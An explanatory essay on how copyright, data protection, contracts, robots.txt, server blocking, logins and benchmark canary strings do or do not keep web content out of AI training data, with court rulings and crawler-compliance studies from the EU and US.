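A developer has little legal reason to buy a licence for an old public article unless the law could stop it from using a free copy. The law's reach depends partly on who has the copy. One organisation may fetch a page, another may pass the copy on, and a third may train a model on it, and most of the relevant rules bind only some of these organisations.

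| Rule | Whoever fetches the page | Whoever passes on a copy | A developer who trains on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright opt-out | Bound, except for scientific research | Needs a separate legal basis to publish whole articles | Probably bound, for copies it makes in the EU |
| EU AI Act | Not bound | Not bound | Must have a policy for honouring opt-outs |
| US computer access law | Probably free to fetch | Not bound | Not bound |
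| A website's terms | Bound if it agreed to them | Bound if it agreed to them | Rarely bound |
| US copyright | Depends on fair use | Depends on fair use | Depends on fair use |
| EU data protection law | Bound | Bound | Bound |

Several of these answers rest on rulings that a higher court could change.

### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means any automated analysis to find such things as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this permission doesn't apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. A developer then needs the rightsholder's consent.

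Article 3 has a separate exception for research organisations, libraries and museums that mine works for scientific research. Rightsholders can't opt out of it, and Lawenda notes that a contract can't override it. The general exception in Article 4 lacks that protection, so a website's terms may exclude it.

Both exceptions allow copying but not publishing. An archive that offers whole articles for download in the EU therefore needs another legal basis. A publisher may have a stronger claim against the archive than against a developer who trains on the archive's files, but Common Crawl is an American organisation, which makes a European claim against it harder to pursue.

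The AI Act adds a duty that applies only to developers. Article 53(1)(c) requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by finding and honouring reservations. Under the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the developer trained the model. That matters because copyright law is territorial, so a developer who copies and trains in the United States can argue that EU copyright law doesn't cover what it did there.

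### Does a reservation follow the work?

In the local newspaper example, CCBot saved an article in 2019, the newspaper refused CCBot in 2023, and a developer downloads the article as part of FineWeb in 2026. The download makes a new copy, and each new copy needs its own legal basis. Article 4(3) refers to works that their rightsholders have reserved and doesn't mention web addresses. On this reading, the newspaper's refusal applies to the developer, even though CCBot did nothing wrong in 2019. This would give some legal force to Nottingham's proposal that a site's current policy should govern new models.

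The developer could answer that the reservation wasn't made in an "appropriate" manner for that copy, because a machine-readable reservation is meant for programs to find, and a program that has only a forum's repost can't find the newspaper's robots.txt. This defence is reasonable for the repost but weak for FineWeb, which lists each page's original address. The AI Act calls for developers to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify reservations, and looking up an address is simpler than that. The EU's top court hasn't decided the question.

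The newspaper's refusal could also be worded too narrowly. Lawenda describes an Amsterdam case about a news monitoring service in which the court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. On that reasoning, a newspaper that refused only GPTBot may not have reserved its rights against anyone else, including a developer who gets the article from Common Crawl. However, a Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine.

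National laws differ too. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law doesn't prescribe a form. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted opt-out protocols in the winter of 2025–26, but it hadn't published one by October 2026.

It is also unclear whether an opt-out that a platform sets by default counts as the rightsholder's decision. If it doesn't, most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs that Lawenda counted could have no legal effect.

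### Kneschke v. LAION

In the leading European case on training datasets, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B image dataset, over one photograph. LAION had downloaded the photograph from a stock agency's website to check that the caption matched it, then published the link and caption in a dataset. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading.

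The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. Companies used LAION's datasets to train commercial models, but the court didn't think this mattered because LAION gave the datasets away. The judges added that terms written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, though they didn't need to decide this.

Kneschke lost again in December 2025, when the Hamburg appeal court held that both the research exception and the general exception covered the download. The general exception applied because the agency's terms weren't machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy. According to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, the test is whether an automated process can detect the reservation and act on it without human interpretation. The court did treat the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own, which helps photographers because it means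 a licensee's refusal can count.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of its decision.

The case concerns only LAION's own copy. LAION's research exception doesn't cover a company that downloads the pictures again from the dataset's links, so that company must look for reservations of rights itself. The exception can therefore make it lawful to supply companies with a dataset of works they aren't allowed to use because the owners have reserved their rights. That use is still illegal, but the photographer has to discover it and sue each company.

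### The code of practice

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. In its copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories promise to obey robots.txt if they use crawlers or have others use them on their behalf. On an ordinary reading, a developer who downloads Common Crawl's files does neither, so the promise would not apply.

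Earlier drafts covered data from other suppliers. The second draft expected developers to check copyright compliance before signing contracts for datasets and, for private datasets, to seek assurances from the supplier, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to find out whether a supplier's crawlers followed robots.txt, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) explains. The final version dropped this provision. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, reports in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the drafting group's chair had cited criticism from every category of stakeholder.

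The deleted measure wouldn't have helped our newspaper much. A developer who asked whether Common Crawl's crawler follows robots.txt would have learned that it does, and the measure didn't require anyone to ask whether the newspaper had since refused.

The final code also states that it doesn't affect how copyright law applies to content that third parties have crawled. A developer could comply with the code and still infringe copyright by training on an archived page. But the newspaper couldn't easily use the code's complaints procedure, which covers breaches of the code's own commitments.

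COMMUNIA objected to the focus on crawling when it appeared in the code's third draft. Its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) gives the example of Meta using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download collections that included pirated books. This isn't web crawling, so the code's commitments wouldn't apply, although the AI Act's duty does.

### Like Company v. Google

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. The publisher relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications.

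Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he wants the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical. One reason is that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training, but he cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

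According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar would not let developers use the permission to collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or to get round technical protection. They must also honour reservations, which he accepts can be made through either robots.txt or Google-Extended. He thinks even a website's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. Language models now read contracts quite well, so this could make many more written refusals effective than the Hamburg court's test for 2021 did.

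Common Crawl is unlikely to count as an obviously illegal source. Szpunar's condition of lawful access would therefore stop developers from using pirate libraries but not from using crawl archives.

Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers is more useful to publishers. He considers that a chatbot provider can infringe by bypassing a barrier such as a paywall, or by giving an answer that recognisably reuses an article's wording to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles they make freely accessible.

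The test for wording depends on the chatbot's answer, not on how it got the article. A publisher might therefore be able to use the test against an answer based on an archived or scraped copy, although Szpunar was considering articles retrieved from the publisher's own site. Like Company itself may not benefit, as Szpunar doubts that Gemini's summary of the dolphin story meets his test. The summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. The judges don't have to follow his advice and haven't set a date for their judgment.

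### Fetching public pages in the United States

American courts have given site owners little power to stop people from fetching public pages. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ, a company that analysed its members' public profiles, to stop scraping them. LinkedIn cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law that forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law probably doesn't apply to pages open to everyone, since nobody needs authorization to see them.

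hiQ still lost in the end. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping, and the trial judge later found that it had broken it. hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop.

However, a contract binds only those who accept it. In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, which sells data scraped from Facebook and Instagram. He held that Meta's terms governed how people used their accounts and didn't prohibit Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

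Judge William Alsup also dismissed X's claims against Bright Data that May, partly because X was trying to use contract and other state law to control posts that belonged to its users. He thought this conflicted with federal copyright law, which lets the copyright owner decide who may copy a work and permits fair use. The judge in Reddit's case against SerpApi later rejected some state-law claims for a similar reason.

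Contracts are even weaker against a developer who gets the page from someone else. A developer who downloads a 2021 article from Common Crawl hasn't agreed to the newspaper's terms and may never have visited its site. The developer does accept Common Crawl's terms. If Common Crawl added a ban on AI training to them, as publishers want, it could enforce the ban, but the newspaper probably couldn't.

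### Fair use and the source of the copy

American copyright law has no equivalent of the European opt-out. A developer who copies without permission usually relies on fair use. Judges decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original. A robots.txt refusal isn't one of these four factors, though it may help show that the developer knew the owner objected.

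In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in lawsuits against developers that had trained models on books. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, and so was scanning printed books it had bought. But he held that downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it hadn't shown that its training harmed the market for their books. He warned, though, that training without permission would often be illegal.

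The two judges gave different weight to piracy. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains that Alsup considered the acquisition of the books separately from the training. Chhabria considered them together and found that the purpose of Meta's copying favoured fair use, even though some of the books came from pirate collections.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026. It covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to destroy any model. The authors had lost their claim over the training itself and were paid because of how Anthropic got the books.

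A web publisher would struggle to repeat this, because Common Crawl isn't a pirate library and CCBot was free to visit our newspaper in 2019. To use Alsup's reasoning, the newspaper would have to show that someone broke the law by making the copy or passing it on. It might have a better chance with subscriber-only articles that CCBot collected because the paywall relied on code in the browser.

Limited damages are another obstacle. The settlement covered only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office. Timely registration lets an owner claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proving a loss, but few bloggers register their work. News sites have been able to register their updates in batches since 2024, but registering a 2021 article now wouldn't allow statutory damages for copying that began before registration.

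The ROSS Intelligence case is more encouraging for rightsholders, because ROSS's fair use defence failed even though it got its material through an intermediary. ROSS wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, wouldn't give it a licence. ROSS hired another company, LegalEase, which used Westlaw's case summaries to write roughly 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers. ROSS then trained its tool on these. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this was not fair use.

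So a developer can be liable even if it never touched the original source. But ROSS was building a direct competitor, and Westlaw isn't on the open web. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. An AI search product that replaces visits to a newspaper's website resembles ROSS's tool more than a general chatbot does.

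There will be many test cases. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month.

### Personal data

European data protection law reaches copies held by others better than copyright law does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person even if it is public, and everyone who processes that information has their own duties. Someone named in an old article can therefore make separate requests to a search engine, a data broker and an AI developer. In 2014 the EU's top court required Google to remove search results about a Spanish man's old debts, even though the newspaper could keep the page online.

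Under the right to erasure in Article 17, an organisation that has made personal data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies removed. Another article requires organisations to inform recipients of the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An archive with anonymous downloaders can hardly inform them all. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for journalism and some archiving.

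Clearview AI shows how hard these rules can be to enforce. The American company collected more than 30 billion photographs from the public web and sells a service, mainly to police, that identifies people by their faces. In 2022 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it 20 million euros and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. Clearview didn't show that it had complied, so the CNIL demanded another 5.2 million euros in 2023. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law didn't apply to it.

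The regulators had no doubt that the law covered public photographs, but they couldn't make a company with no presence in Europe obey it. OpenAI and Google are much easier to regulate than a small scraping company abroad because they have a lot of European business to lose.

### What deletion does to a trained model

Even a rightsholder who wins may not get the work out of a model. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a small batch of texts. In its simplest form, a step is

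θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × g(θ(t), B)

where θ(t) is the set of parameters after t steps, B is the batch, g gives the direction in which prediction errors grow fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Once training has finished, nothing in the model refers back to the files. Deleting the article from the dataset therefore doesn't change the parameters.

The developer can't simply subtract the article's adjustment either. Each later step started from parameters the article had already influenced, so every later adjustment would have been slightly different without the article.

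Training a new model without the article removes the article's influence if the developer finds every repost and avoids text generated by the old model. Retraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so developers are unlikely to do it for one article. A more practical option is to collect removal requests and apply them to the next model, though the old one may stay in use for years.

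Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To remove one text, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 parts, one removal takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But 20 random removals would affect about 13 of the parts on average, and 100 would affect nearly all of them. Splitting the data also tends to worsen the results, so the method is poorly suited to large language models.

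Other forms of machine unlearning adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted text. They are much cheaper, but it's hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped producing it. In a 2024 experiment, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter with less precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Later methods may do better, but to prove that one has worked, a developer ideally needs a comparison model that was never trained on the text, which means doing the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

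Developers can also filter a model's answers. Signatories of the EU code promise technical safeguards against answers that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. Earlier drafts of the code also tried to limit what the model itself memorised, but the drafters dropped this limit because, according to COMMUNIA, "memorisation" has no legal definition. A filter may satisfy a newspaper that mainly objects to a chatbot reciting its articles, but it won't satisfy one that objects to the training.

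### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators have occasionally required companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children who used its diet app.

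Both companies had collected the data from their own users, and their models were small and specialised. There seems to be no comparable order against a large general-purpose language model, although authorities have claimed the power to make one. The EU's data protection regulators said in a joint opinion in December 2024 that they could order the erasure of a model trained unlawfully on personal data. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its work.

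In a copyright claim, a court may first have to decide whether a model is a copy of its training data. On 4 November 2025, London's High Court held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, holding that a model contains copies of lyrics it has memorised and can reproduce. The Munich approach would protect famous songs more than ordinary news articles, most of which a model can't reproduce.

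A court deciding whether to order a model destroyed would have to weigh the value of one publisher's articles against that of a model millions of people use, and damages will usually seem more proportionate. If the developer had already released the model for download, destroying its own copy would leave the downloaded copies in use.

### Can a rightsholder trace the route?

A rightsholder can't use most of these rules without knowing who used the work. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar's answer is the summary of training content that the AI Act requires developers to publish, which is supposed to help rightsholders exercise their rights. But Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer may list its main datasets and describe the rest in general terms, which is too vague to show a publisher whether the developer used a particular article.

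In court, the publisher Like Company had no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, so Szpunar called its questions about training hypothetical. A publisher therefore needs evidence to get a ruling on training, but the developer has nearly all of that evidence.

The code of practice doesn't fill the gap. Signatories promise to publish information about their own crawlers and how they handle reservations, but someone else's crawler collected the newspaper's article. COMMUNIA's complaint that the final version had abandoned all its public disclosure commitments is slightly overstated, because this promise remains.

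In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial. A publisher can use this to learn which datasets a developer downloaded, and when. But the publisher first needs a plausible case and a good deal of money, and court orders may keep what it learns confidential.

The GDPR again goes further by letting a person ask an organisation for any available information about where it got their data. The newspaper has no such right over its article, though the reporter who wrote it could ask where the developer got her name. The developer would then have to find it in trillions of words of training text, and its records might show only that the page came from a public dataset.

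## What blocking and restricted access achieve

A site owner who can't use the law against old copies can still try to prevent new ones. The table lists the main measures, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Whom it stops | What stays open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | Crawlers that obey, including CCBot | Scrapers that ignore it, search results, reposts | Small, unless it also turns away search engines or archives |
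| Blocking by crawler name | Crawlers that give their real name | Scrapers that give another name, search results, reposts | Some technical work, and search visibility if a crawler has two jobs |
| Network-level blocking | Many disguised scrapers too | The best-disguised scrapers, search results, reposts | Dependence on a provider, and some lost readers and archive copies |
| Login or payment enforced by the server | Anyone without an account, including CCBot and web archives | Subscribers who copy or share text | Most casual readers, much search traffic, the public archive copy |
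| Contract with each recipient | Whoever signs | Everyone else | Negotiation, and a small audience |
| Never publishing | Everyone, apart from leaks and theft | Nothing public | All public readers |

None of these measures removes copies that people already have, though a contract can forbid a developer from using such copies, wherever they came from. If an image dataset contains only links, blocking can also work after the dataset is released, because users still have to download the pictures.

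### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, using two small websites. One site refused all crawlers with a `*` group, and the other listed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched robots.txt but took the pages anyway, and ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file.

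The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's own fetchers obeyed robots.txt. But apps in ChatGPT's store often fetch pages through crawlers that other companies run, and only one of those 23 crawlers obeyed it. Twenty never requested the file. A site owner could hardly have refused them by name, because few people have heard of them.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a busy university website. The researchers used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first, the site's original file, closed only a few pages. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third limited them to one folder, and the fourth closed the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions. Under the full ban, the researchers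 measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

| Crawler | Compliance with the full ban |
|---|---|
| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 20% |
| Applebot | 4% |
| Bytespider | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome, a browser that programs control | 1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less than lenient ones. Average compliance was 62 per cent when crawlers were asked to wait 30 seconds between requests, 31 per cent when they were allowed into only one folder, and 26 per cent when they were banned entirely. But many crawlers already waited 30 seconds before they were asked to, which inflates the first figure. Crawlers that collect AI data complied most with the full ban, at 77 per cent. GPTBot sent about 70 per cent of its requests to forbidden pages when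 one folder was open, then obeyed the full ban completely. A site that leaves only its press kit open may therefore run a greater risk than one that bans crawlers entirely.

Applebot's score is odd, because it obeyed robots.txt in the test by Liu and colleagues. Apple tells site owners that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a robots.txt file has none for Applebot. The university's file allowed Googlebot, so Applebot may have been following that policy.

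Some visitors also use a false name. Kim and colleagues found that visits under 18 crawler names occasionally came from unexpected networks. Only 33 of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name looked false, but the university in the study already filtered out many impostors, so other sites may get more.

### Newer measurements

These experiments are more than a year old, and the worst compliance problems seem to be in retrieval. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's fetcher is reaching sites that disallow it. This replaces the 2024 finding that the fetcher obeyed robots.txt, and it fits OpenAI's warning that the file may not apply to visits that users initiate.

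Most of the recent figures on AI bots bypassing robots.txt come from TollBit, which monitors bots and has a commercial interest in the problem because it helps publishers charge them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the figure was 30 per cent by the fourth quarter. PPC Land reports that about 15 per cent of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified in Europe reached disallowed addresses in the first half of 2026. That figure covers one region and leaves out training crawlers, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

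AI crawlers rarely request robots.txt in one recent dataset, but the low rate is compatible with full compliance. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data from ScalePost, which tracks AI crawlers on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per property per day. A crawler needs to read the file only about once a day, however many pages it fetches.

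### Refusing to send the page

A server can also refuse to send a page. The simplest method is to return an error to any request that carries the name of an AI crawler, such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. This stops crawlers that ignore robots.txt but use their real names, as Bytespider did.

With network-level blocking, a company such as Cloudflare receives each request before the site does. It can compare the name a visitor gives with the visitor's network address and behaviour, then return an error, a puzzle or a decoy page instead of the article. Because it handles traffic for many sites, it may notice a scraper that visits each of them only a few times. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare found in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared names and switching networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its crawler. Perplexity disputed this.

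Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's switch for blocking AI bots by sending requests to their own site under hundreds of crawler names. The switch blocked 17 AI crawlers but let others through, including Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. Cloudflare didn't publish the list of blocked crawlers, so a site owner couldn't easily tell which ones could still get in. The test didn't measure how well the switch blocks scrapers that hide their names.

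Of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, at least 1,433 (14 per cent) blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names at the server. Only 35 of those sites also refused them by name in robots.txt. A site that relies on blocking alone may leave no lasting record of its refusal. In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found 715 popular sites that blocked its program from reading their robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no rules. The Apertus developers also kept old pages from such sites. An owner who blocks crawlers should therefore keep robots.txt readable and also state the refusal there.

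Google is difficult to block because Googlebot gathers pages for search, and few sites can do without appearing in its results. Even owners with the strictest blocking therefore have to admit Googlebot and rely on Google to honour a refusal of Google-Extended, which is only a request.

Publishers increasingly block all bots by default and allow only those they list. In May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns the Wall Street Journal, switched to a robots.txt that disallows all bots except a list of more than 60. The list includes three of OpenAI's bots because OpenAI has a licence, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). People Inc. went further and enforces its list on the server. It now blocks more than 30,000 bots, up from 2,000. Bay City News, a smaller newsroom in California, also turned to blocking after AI bots ignored its instructions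 to stay out (Nakashima, 2026).

### Who can use these tools

Individual creators have much less control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Nearly all wanted some way to block crawlers. Of the 38 who knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. Liu and colleagues recruited through artists' own networks, and 83 per cent of the artists had already taken some action against AI, so artists in general probably know less about robots.txt and take less action.

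Many artists couldn't have edited robots.txt anyway. In a sample of 1,182 artists' websites, more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace had a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, which 49 of 293 artists had turned on.

Defaults matter for blocking as they do for opt-outs. When Liu and colleagues measured adoption in 2024, Cloudflare customers had to turn on AI crawler blocking themselves, and only 5.7 per cent of the popular Cloudflare sites whose settings the researchers could determine had done so. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

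### What blocking costs

A newspaper that refuses AI crawlers may lose some readers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 large newspaper websites, 24 of which refused AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point. They compared each refusing site's traffic before and after the refusal with traffic at sites that hadn't yet refused or never did. Visits fell by about 7 per cent in the six weeks after a refusal.

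Two other sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. One source was a panel of households, which matters because a fall in total visits might only mean fewer bots. The effect also became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks, and the researchers found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th.

Blocking also seems unlikely to have reduced traffic so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But a chatbot keeps what it learned in training, and chatbots sent newspapers few visitors before May 2024, when the main analysis ends. The researchers did, however, replace the real blocking dates with random ones, and in two of their three tests no set of random dates produced as large a fall. The study gives large newspapers a reason to watch their traffic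 after blocking, but it doesn't prove that blocking drives readers away. Its results may also not apply in 2026, when many more people get their news from AI search.

Hard blocks can cause other problems. A puzzle meant to stop bots annoys some readers, and a rule against unfamiliar crawlers may keep out a university researcher or a new search engine. It can also keep out the Wayback Machine, which some publishers now block on purpose.

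### Logins, payment and contracts

A login works better than blocking because the server sends the article only to people with an account and doesn't have to detect bots. CCBot doesn't log in, so the article never enters Common Crawl, and the Wayback Machine normally can't save it either. This works only if the server withholds the text. A paywall that relies on code in the browser fails because the server still sends the full article.

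Requiring a login loses the publisher readers, because people who follow a link to a login page often leave. The publisher can show everyone the first paragraph and give Googlebot the full text, which Google allows for subscription articles, but then Google has a copy and the publisher has to block other crawlers that pose as Googlebot. Subscribers can still paste articles into forums or share their passwords. They may also ask an AI agent to read the page in a browser that is already logged in, which makes the agent look like a paying customer to the server.

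The publisher can forbid all this in its terms, which subscribers have at least agreed to. A contract with an AI developer could go further and require the developer to leave the publisher's articles out of training even if they arrive through Common Crawl or a scraping service. The four companies behind the shared training instruction haven't promised this, which is partly why Paul Bannister of Raptive, quoted by Abu-Fadel, calls the instruction "window dressing." But a contract binds only the developer who signs it, and few site owners are important enough to get one.

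### How much a model loses by honouring refusals

Developers who badly need the refused pages have a strong reason to look for copies. Fan and colleagues tried to measure that need with the data compliance gap, which is the score of a model trained on everything minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained only on sites that haven't refused. For the two 1.5-billion-parameter models they compared, the gap in general knowledge was practically zero.

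The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused. This took out about another 4 per cent of the text, but the average score fell by only 0.2 points. Scores on questions about political claims and facts that change over time didn't fall. The researchers attribute this to reposted articles and to other sites that report the same facts.

To measure how much a model loses in medicine when sites refuse permission, researchers further trained a model built only on permitted text, with or without pages from medical sites that had refused. Adding the pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent. A shorter training run showed no gain on the biomedical questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A plausible reason for the loss is the amount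 of text involved, since nine large medical sites that had refused accounted for about 10 billion tokens, against about 1 billion for ten large news sites.

However, tests on small models may not show how much a newspaper is worth as training data. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. The model trained on everything scored 28.9 per cent, and the one trained without the sites that refused access scored 27.5 per cent. GPT-4o scored 89.8 per cent without being shown the articles. The small models had learned so little of this material that removing it could hardly lower their scores.

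Based on these results, honouring opt-outs seems to do little harm to a general-purpose model. Developers therefore have less reason to look for opted-out pages and less excuse for keeping them, which weakens the premise that someone will want the copies.

The same results may be less welcome to publishers. If a model does just as well without any news sites, even an industry-wide refusal gives publishers little power to demand payment for training. Medical publishers have more bargaining power because developers would lose more by honouring their refusals, but that also gives developers more reason to use old copies.

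The gap may grow as more sites refuse. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models a web in which the best publishers close first and the remaining text gets worse. It cites evidence that about 25 per cent of the top thousand sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10 per cent of the top million. Fan and colleagues used refusals as of January 2025, so their result doesn't rule out a wider gap later.

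### Test questions and canary strings

People who write tests for AI models have a special reason to keep the tests out of training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Many test authors therefore add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it. Developers can do this with a simple text search. If a model can complete the code, it has probably trained on text that contained it.

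BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that hundreds of researchers published in 2022, has a canary in its files. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left those tests out of its published results.

Even a careful developer can miss copies. Suppose an evaluator publishes 1,000 questions in a file that begins with a canary. Someone reposts the questions and answers as a spreadsheet. A research paper prints 20 as examples, forum users argue about 50 more, and a student translates some into Spanish. None of these copies includes the canary, so the developer's filter removes the original file but keeps the copies.

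Even a small leak of test questions into the training data can put a model ahead of a slightly better one. If a model would normally get 60 per cent right but has memorised 100 of the 1,000 questions, it scores 64 per cent (0.9 × 60 + 10). The developer can search the training data for the questions, but this finds only exact copies, not translations.

Some researchers make their data harder to copy automatically. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, puts its questions online in a password-protected file and prints the password next to it. People can open the file easily, but a crawler saves only scrambled data. The protection ends when someone posts the questions as ordinary text.

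Evaluators often keep some or all of their questions private. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models showed little difference.

Private tests have problems too. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, and had access to much of it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. To avoid relying on such promises, an evaluator has to keep some questions from the developer until the test, then replace them afterwards.

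### When partial withholding is enough

Most site owners don't need the near-total secrecy that a test requires. A newspaper may be satisfied if the main AI products can't use its new articles without paying, even if its old ones are in FineWeb. This is the strongest argument against the conclusion that public data can't be reliably withheld.

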